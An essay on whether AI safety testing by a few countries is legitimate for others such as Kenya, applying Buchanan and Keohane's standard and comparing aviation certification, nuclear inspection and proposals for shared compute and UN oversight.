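Much of the vocabulary for discussing legitimacy comes from research on the EU, whose institutions make decisions for people with little direct control over them. *Governing in Europe* (Scharpf, 1999) separates two grounds for accepting such decisions: input legitimacy, which comes from people's participation, usually through elections, and output legitimacy, which comes from solving people's problems. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) adds throughput legitimacy, which depends on the process between participation and results. A good process is efficient and open to scrutiny, consults organised groups, and lets others hold the decision-makers responsible.

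For AI testing, each of these grounds raises a different question. Does anyone in Kenya have a say in which dangers the testers look for? Can outsiders see how the tests work and object to them? Do the tests find flaws that developers then fix?

Scharpf concluded that the EU has to rely mainly on results for its legitimacy, because Europeans lack a strong enough common identity, as Schmidt explains. Humanity has even less of one, so AI testing would have to rely on results even more. But foreigners cannot easily see the results. A test that misses a dangerous ability looks the same from outside as a test of a harmless model, and people in Kenya, for example, cannot tell the two apart unless the testers show how they reached their conclusions.

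### A standard for global institutions

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a standard for bodies such as the World Trade Organization. By their standard, a legitimate institution has the right to rule, which means that people have moral reasons to follow its rules, even the ones they dislike. AI safety institutes claim less authority, since they make no rules for foreigners and only need others to take their findings seriously.

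Buchanan and Keohane reject three simpler standards for legitimacy. The consent of states is not enough, because many governments abuse their own citizens and so have no legitimacy to pass on. The consent of democracies is better, but a weak democracy may have little choice but to take part, and democratic governments tend to neglect foreigners' interests. Giving everyone in the world an equal say is unrealistic, because there is no global public or political structure to support it.

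By their own standard, an institution should normally have the continuing consent of democratic states that respect people's rights. It must not persist in serious injustice, and it must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide much better. Its conduct must broadly match its stated procedures and goals. It must also give outsiders the information they need to judge whether it meets these conditions, and let them challenge its aims and whom it answers to.

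An institution's legitimacy depends partly on outsiders, because they have to use the information about it. Buchanan and Keohane compare these outsiders to an independent mechanic who inspects a used car. If the seller refuses the inspection, the buyer will reasonably suspect the car. Buchanan and Keohane also expect scattered outside experts to keep officials honest, since officials cannot predict what the experts will piece together.

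### The argument against present oversight

The case that testing by a few countries lacks legitimacy for the rest runs as follows:

1. Whoever exposes people to a serious risk owes them credible assurance that the risk is under control.
2. Assurance is credible only if someone independent of the developer and its government can check it.
3. Checking takes computing power, access to the model and money.
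4. A few countries and companies hold most of these.
5. So present oversight is not legitimate for most countries.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because Britain is independent of both American developers and the US government. If British testers check an American model, someone independent has checked it, and that is as true for Kenyans as for Britons. The argument needs a further premise, either that independent testers have no secure access or that a checker must also answer to the people who rely on it.

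The interruption of British access in September 2026 supports the claim about secure access. The claim that a checker must answer to everyone who relies on it is more disputed, and most of the objections below relate to it.

### Who owes assurance to whom

A country worried about a model can refuse to use it, but this gives only partial protection. At a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados on November 23, 2026, someone asked the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a developer's models in an emergency. She said yes, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), and also agreed that a developer should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. The kill switch would not prevent such an attack if the agent were running abroad.

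Poor countries are also less able to recover. High-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures that a UN envoy cites in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

It is harder to say who must provide the assurance. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", or assuming that an institution has a duty just because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. British taxpayers do not owe Barbados a test merely because their institute could run one. The developer owes something because it creates the risk and profits from the model. A government that stops foreign testers from examining the model takes on some of that responsibility, because it has removed an assurance others relied on.

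This duty supports the proposal that AI companies pay for independent testing through a common fund, as long as someone else chooses the testers.

### Trust in delegated expertise

Most countries could not certify an aircraft as safe themselves, so they rely on the regulator in the manufacturer's country. Under international rules, countries recognise each other's airworthiness certificates if these meet common minimum standards. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres named aviation, medicine and nuclear energy as technologies that earned trust because their makers had to answer for them. Perhaps Kenya could rely on American testers for AI as it does on American engineers for aircraft.

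The Boeing 737 MAX shows the limits of this trust. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The US regulator had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, and other countries had largely accepted the result. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did. European regulators later did their own review and test flights, and cleared it about ten weeks after the Americans. Recognition of another country's certification works in aviation partly because other competent regulators can withdraw it.

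The second crash was in Ethiopia, which had the right under international rules to lead the investigation. Ethiopia lacked the equipment to read the damaged flight recorders, so it sent them to France, which had no responsibility for certifying the aircraft. A country without its own laboratory could still choose an independent one. No comparable international rule entitles a country to a developer's records after an AI agent causes damage there.

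AI also lacks the common minimum standards that aviation has. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body of 40 experts, reports that companies largely design the methods used to evaluate them, and that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share. The panel concludes that without standardised independent assessment like that used for medicines and aircraft, assurance "largely depends on developer goodwill".

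The aviation case therefore weakens the premise about independence but doesn't refute it. Kenya doesn't need to check every model itself, but several testers need to be able to check every model and to disagree publicly with the developer and its government.

By this measure, the world has more credible information about some Chinese models than about American ones. Anyone with enough hardware can test GLM-5.2 without permission from its developer or the Chinese government, and outsiders have found that its safeguards are very weak. The closed American models are probably safer, but outsiders can verify less about them.

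### Nuclear inspection as shared checking

Most countries that rely on nuclear inspections could not carry them out alone, so the International Atomic Energy Agency does it for them. It employs inspectors of many nationalities, its members share the cost roughly according to their wealth, and a board of 35 countries oversees it. It can also have laboratories in different countries analyse samples from the same site. A country with no nuclear scientists still gets information from people who do not all work for one government.

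A similar inspectorate for AI would answer much of the argument. Its staff could test models on the developer's servers, so member countries would not need their own supercomputers. Kenyan staff could write the Swahili tests and help decide which risks to examine. Unlike a national institute, the inspectorate would have to answer to all its members.

Auditing 20 models a year would cost a modest $12 million, using the upper estimate of $600,000 for the basic audit that Brundage and colleagues describe. That is about 1% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety and related work in 2026. However, the audit estimate is loose, and deeper inspections would cost far more.

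The main difficulty is getting countries to consent to inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept only the inspections they volunteer for. An AI inspectorate would have to inspect the United States and China, the two countries best able to refuse. The treaty also gave countries benefits in return for inspections, including access to civilian nuclear technology. For AI companies, market access could be an incentive. According to allAfrica, French President Emmanuel Macron wants to make it conditional on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety that France sponsored.

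The science of AI testing is also less settled than that of nuclear inspection. Inspectors can weigh uranium with standard instruments, but the institutes in the international network got different scores when they asked the same AI model the same questions. An AI inspectorate would have to publish its methods and expect to revise them often.

### What checking costs, and when duplication is wasteful

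Checking a tester's work takes far fewer resources than testing a model from scratch. Suppose the British institute released 2,000 transcripts of its tests and had scored 5% of them wrongly. A reviewer in Nairobi who read 60 of them, chosen at random, would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The review would take time and expertise but no GPUs.

Buchanan and Keohane suggest an even easier check, which is whether an institution answers reasonable requests for information. Outsiders may find it much harder to tell whether the institution is effective. Buchanan and Keohane argue that if it persistently refuses such requests, outsiders can presume that it is illegitimate.

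Neither check would reveal a danger that nobody tested for. Someone who suspects that a model helps with mobile-money fraud in Swahili has to put new questions to it, which requires access to the model and some money. The premise that checking needs all three resources therefore holds for new tests, but only partly for checks on old ones.

Strong evidence shows that a few countries and companies hold most of the resources. In 2025, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and all other countries had 10%, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel also reports that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models that year, compared with 35 in China and 13 in all other countries. Participation in governance is similarly uneven. The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* examined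 seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries took part in all of them, and 118 took part in none.

Having every country test models separately would be wasteful. If each of the 193 UN members commissioned its own basic audit of a model, at $300,000 to $600,000 per audit, the total would be $58 million to $116 million. If they split the bill for one shared audit equally, each would pay at most about $3,100.

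Some duplication is still worthwhile. Singapore corrected its score in the network's first joint exercise because the American and British institutes had run the same test. Adding teams also makes it more likely that someone will find rare faults. If each team has an independent 10% chance of finding a particular flaw, five teams have a 41% chance of finding it at least once, and 20 teams have an 88% chance. The gain is smaller if the teams all use the same tests, so a new team in Accra would be most useful if it tried something that the London team had not.

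### The security risk of wider access

More testers also mean more chances for a leak. If every organisation with access to a model without safeguards had an independent 1% chance of a serious leak each year, ten organisations would have about a 10% chance of at least one, and 50 would have about 40%. A leak could do far more harm than an extra test would prevent, so governments have good reason to worry. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI expects national security concerns to restrict access to the most powerful models.

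This objection is strong against 50 separate institutes with full access. It is much weaker against one secure facility with staff from 50 countries, because the number of sites and accounts would stay small. A hostile government could still recruit an inspector, just as it could recruit a citizen working at their own country's institute, so the inspectorate would have to vet its staff and record what they did.

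Security also does not justify keeping most findings secret. Testers may need to withhold a working jailbreak or the steps for making a pathogen, but they can still publish how often a model refused, which languages they tested and how many attempts they made.

### Having researchers and having a vote

Research access and political power are separate, though the argument about legitimacy sometimes treats them as one. A country can have excellent safety researchers but no influence over AI policy, or have a vote at the UN without anyone who understands the question.

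Buchanan and Keohane divide accountability into standards, information about whether an institution meets them, and the ability to penalise it if it does not. Independent researchers supply information, while legislatures and governments are better placed to impose penalties. A group in Cape Town that found a dangerous flaw could publish it and embarrass the developer, but only a government could ban the model or fine the company.

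Researchers also do not represent their countries. Kenyan scientists might disagree with each other and with their government about which risks matter. Funding them would give Kenyan voters and officials better information, but no say in what British testers do.

Guterres told the Barbados summit that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body where the whole world is represented. This is a reasonable claim about input legitimacy, and the UN reaches countries that other forums leave out. allAfrica reports that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, had never before taken part in any discussion of AI. But the UN represents governments, including ones that persecute their own citizens. On Buchanan and Keohane's view, a vote by such governments would not by itself make an AI inspectorate legitimate.

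### How legitimate the present testing is

The table applies Buchanan and Keohane's standard to the UK AI Security Institute from the point of view of someone in Kenya. The judgements are rough. The institute would not need to meet every condition perfectly, because the substantive conditions are matters of degree.

| Condition | How far the institute meets it |
|---|---|
| Consent of democracies | Partly. Kenya works with Britain in the international network but has not agreed to rely on British judgements |
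| No serious injustice | Yes, although its tests let models act against real people in July 2026 |
| Better than the feasible alternatives | Yes. Kenya would otherwise depend more on developers and the US government |
| Conduct matches stated aims | Mostly. It disclosed the July incident and submitted to outside review |
| Information for outsiders | Partly. It publishes results and methods, but some details stay confidential |
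| Open to challenge about its aims | Weakly. Smaller network members do not decide which models it tests |

On this evidence, calling present oversight wholly illegitimate for most countries is too strong. British tests find real flaws, and fixing them makes a model safer in Kenya too. Kenyans therefore have good reason to use the findings and to want the institute to continue. They have much less reason to accept it as acting on their behalf, because its priorities are British and it can lose access to models without anyone in Kenya having a say.

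An American test of an American model falls further short of the standard because the developer and the tester answer to the same government. Other countries should treat the results as useful evidence from an interested party.

These judgements could change even if the institutes' work got no worse, because Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution with the alternatives that are feasible at the time. If a shared inspectorate became practical and Britain refused to cooperate with it, the claim that the British institute is the best available would weaken.

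### Remedies and who would control them

Most current proposals would ease the shortage of computing power and money or let more countries help assess the evidence, but few would give independent testers secure access to a closed model.

| Proposal | What it would repair | Who pays | Who decides | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Gavi for AI" | Concentration of compute | Countries and foundations | Separate groups for money, technical needs and distribution | Proposal |
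| Regional GPU pools | Concentration of compute | Governments, businesses and philanthropies | Undecided | Call from the Barbados summit |
| International AI Safety Report | Lack of shared evidence | Mainly Britain | A chair and an expert writing team, with advisers from about 30 countries | Two editions |
| UN scientific panel | Lack of shared evidence | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund | Its 40 members | First report in July 2026 |
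| UN risk management framework | Lack of independent checks | Undecided | UN member states | Call for talks on November 23 |

Gavi is an alliance that has bought vaccines for poorer countries since 2000. Fabro Steibel of ITS Rio, a Brazilian research institute, proposed a similar alliance to buy computing power, according to Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025). One group would collect and account for the money, another would specify what to buy, and a third would decide how to share the computing power. Steibel said Brazil has 1% of the world's data centres but only 0.2% of its computing power.

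At the same event, a Canadian official described a $10 million commitment from Canada's development research agency to build an "equal compute network" with Britain's foreign ministry. If all the money went to renting GPUs at $2.50 per GPU-hour, it would buy 4 million hours, half as many as Britain offered in one open access call. That would be enough for nearly 700 projects that each use an eight-GPU server for a month.

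Vaccines are an imperfect model for computing power. Manufacturers could often sell extra doses cheaply to poor countries without losing richer customers, but a cloud company that sells a GPU-hour cheaply to a university in Accra may have to turn away someone who would pay full price. An OpenAI representative at the event similarly said that the problem is a general shortage as well as unequal access. Joint buying would still help small countries negotiate discounts and avoid paying for idle machines.

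A compute fund could pay for experiments on open-weight models and for ordinary API use, but it could not buy a developer's consent to tests before release, because developers do not sell that consent. If the fund bought API credits in bulk, it could ask for visible reasoning and stable model versions as part of the contract, which a researcher with a $1,000 grant cannot do.

Participants in the Barbados summit proposed shared regional pools of GPUs to give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Guterres has separately proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. Both could support safety research, but only if someone reserves a share of each for it.

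In *Voice and Access in AI*, Adan, Trager and colleagues (2024) consider what could persuade the leading AI countries to share more. The options they discuss range from helping other countries build models to giving them structured access to existing ones. They recommend arrangements that serve both sides' interests, a role in governance for the countries now left out, and safety mechanisms that let access grow while taking the security risk into account.

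This fits the argument better than a plan that supplies only hardware, because it also covers access and influence. But a white paper is not binding, and several of its near-term recommendations, such as wider internet access and better AI education, would take years to produce evaluators. Countries could act sooner on its proposal for stronger regional bodies. The African Union, for instance, could negotiate with a developer on behalf of evaluators in several countries, who would have more bargaining power together than separately.

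The International AI Safety Report summarises research on the risks of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio of LawZero chairs it, and Britain's institute has provided its secretariat. About 100 experts worked on the first edition, published in January 2025, with advisers nominated by some 30 countries. Far more countries were therefore involved in interpreting the evidence than in testing, but a government running the secretariat could still withdraw its support.

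The UN panel has a stronger claim to represent the world. Its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 applicants in over 140 countries, and no more than two share a nationality, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. South Centre (2026) reports that the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to two, with two abstentions. The UN lists eight members under African countries, but it lists them by nationality, and some of the eight have built careers in North America or Europe.

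Members of the UN panel must disclose conflicts of interest and may not take instructions from governments. The UN cannot approve or change the panel's findings. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, so the panel and the International AI Safety Report share some of their leadership.

The panel gives every government the same evidence at the same time, which is an improvement for countries with no evaluators. But it reviews existing research and does not test models, so if developers withhold a result from the institutes, the panel will not have it either. The panel can tell governments that safety assurance depends on developers' goodwill, but it has no regulatory power to change that.

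In Barbados, Guterres called on countries to begin talks on a global framework that would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. He wants it within a year. If it guaranteed access for independent evaluators, it would do more than any of the other proposals to make testing more independent.

The planned framework would be voluntary. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," the UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill said before the summit, according to Global Issues. He described it as something countries could use to build their own safety institutions. It could still help a new institute decide what to ask developers for, but a developer could refuse. The summit also had no plan for a negotiated outcome, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so a successor will have to continue the effort.

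Oversight of AI has some political support. At the UN's high-level meetings in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017. Thirty-two countries and the European Commission have signed a call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models. But the US government has favoured a different approach. In September, President Trump brought together AI executives who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

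### Whether sharing creates dependence

In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) doubt that the leading powers can share AI's benefits without strengthening their own position. The United States and China could use access to AI as they use foreign aid, to win allies and reward loyalty. Countries that accept it would come to depend on the donor, which would still decide what to build and who may have it.

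Poorer countries have shared genetic material for medical research but have usually not received a fair share of the resulting products, such as those developed for pandemics. The UN has called for space exploration to benefit all humankind, yet most countries still have little part in it. These cases show that a promise to share is easy to break, but not that every form of sharing makes the recipient worse off. A Kenyan group that uses donated GPUs to train five researchers, for example, still has those researchers if the donation stops.

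A scheme's terms affect how dependent its recipients become. API credits from one American company create a lot of dependence, because the company can refuse the next application. A fund that pays for several years in advance and rents computing power from suppliers in more than one country creates less. Recipients would also need seats on the fund's board and a right to publish findings that embarrass the donors. Buchanan and Keohane cite as a warning the World Bank, which has long been accountable, but mainly to its biggest donors.

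A country could receive generous access to use AI products without being able to examine them, and it would remain just as reliant on foreign assurances about their safety. At the compute event, OpenAI's representative described offering AI through WhatsApp in places with poor connections. This could be very useful to a farmer, but the farmer's government would learn nothing from it about how the model behaves under attack.

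Wiaterek and Snoeij would rather countries use the bargaining power they already have. Their main example is India, OpenAI's second-largest market. India could make access for its own evaluators a condition of selling there, and offer to test models on behalf of smaller neighbours. Some of those neighbours might not want to rely on India any more than on the United States, but they would at least have a second opinion.
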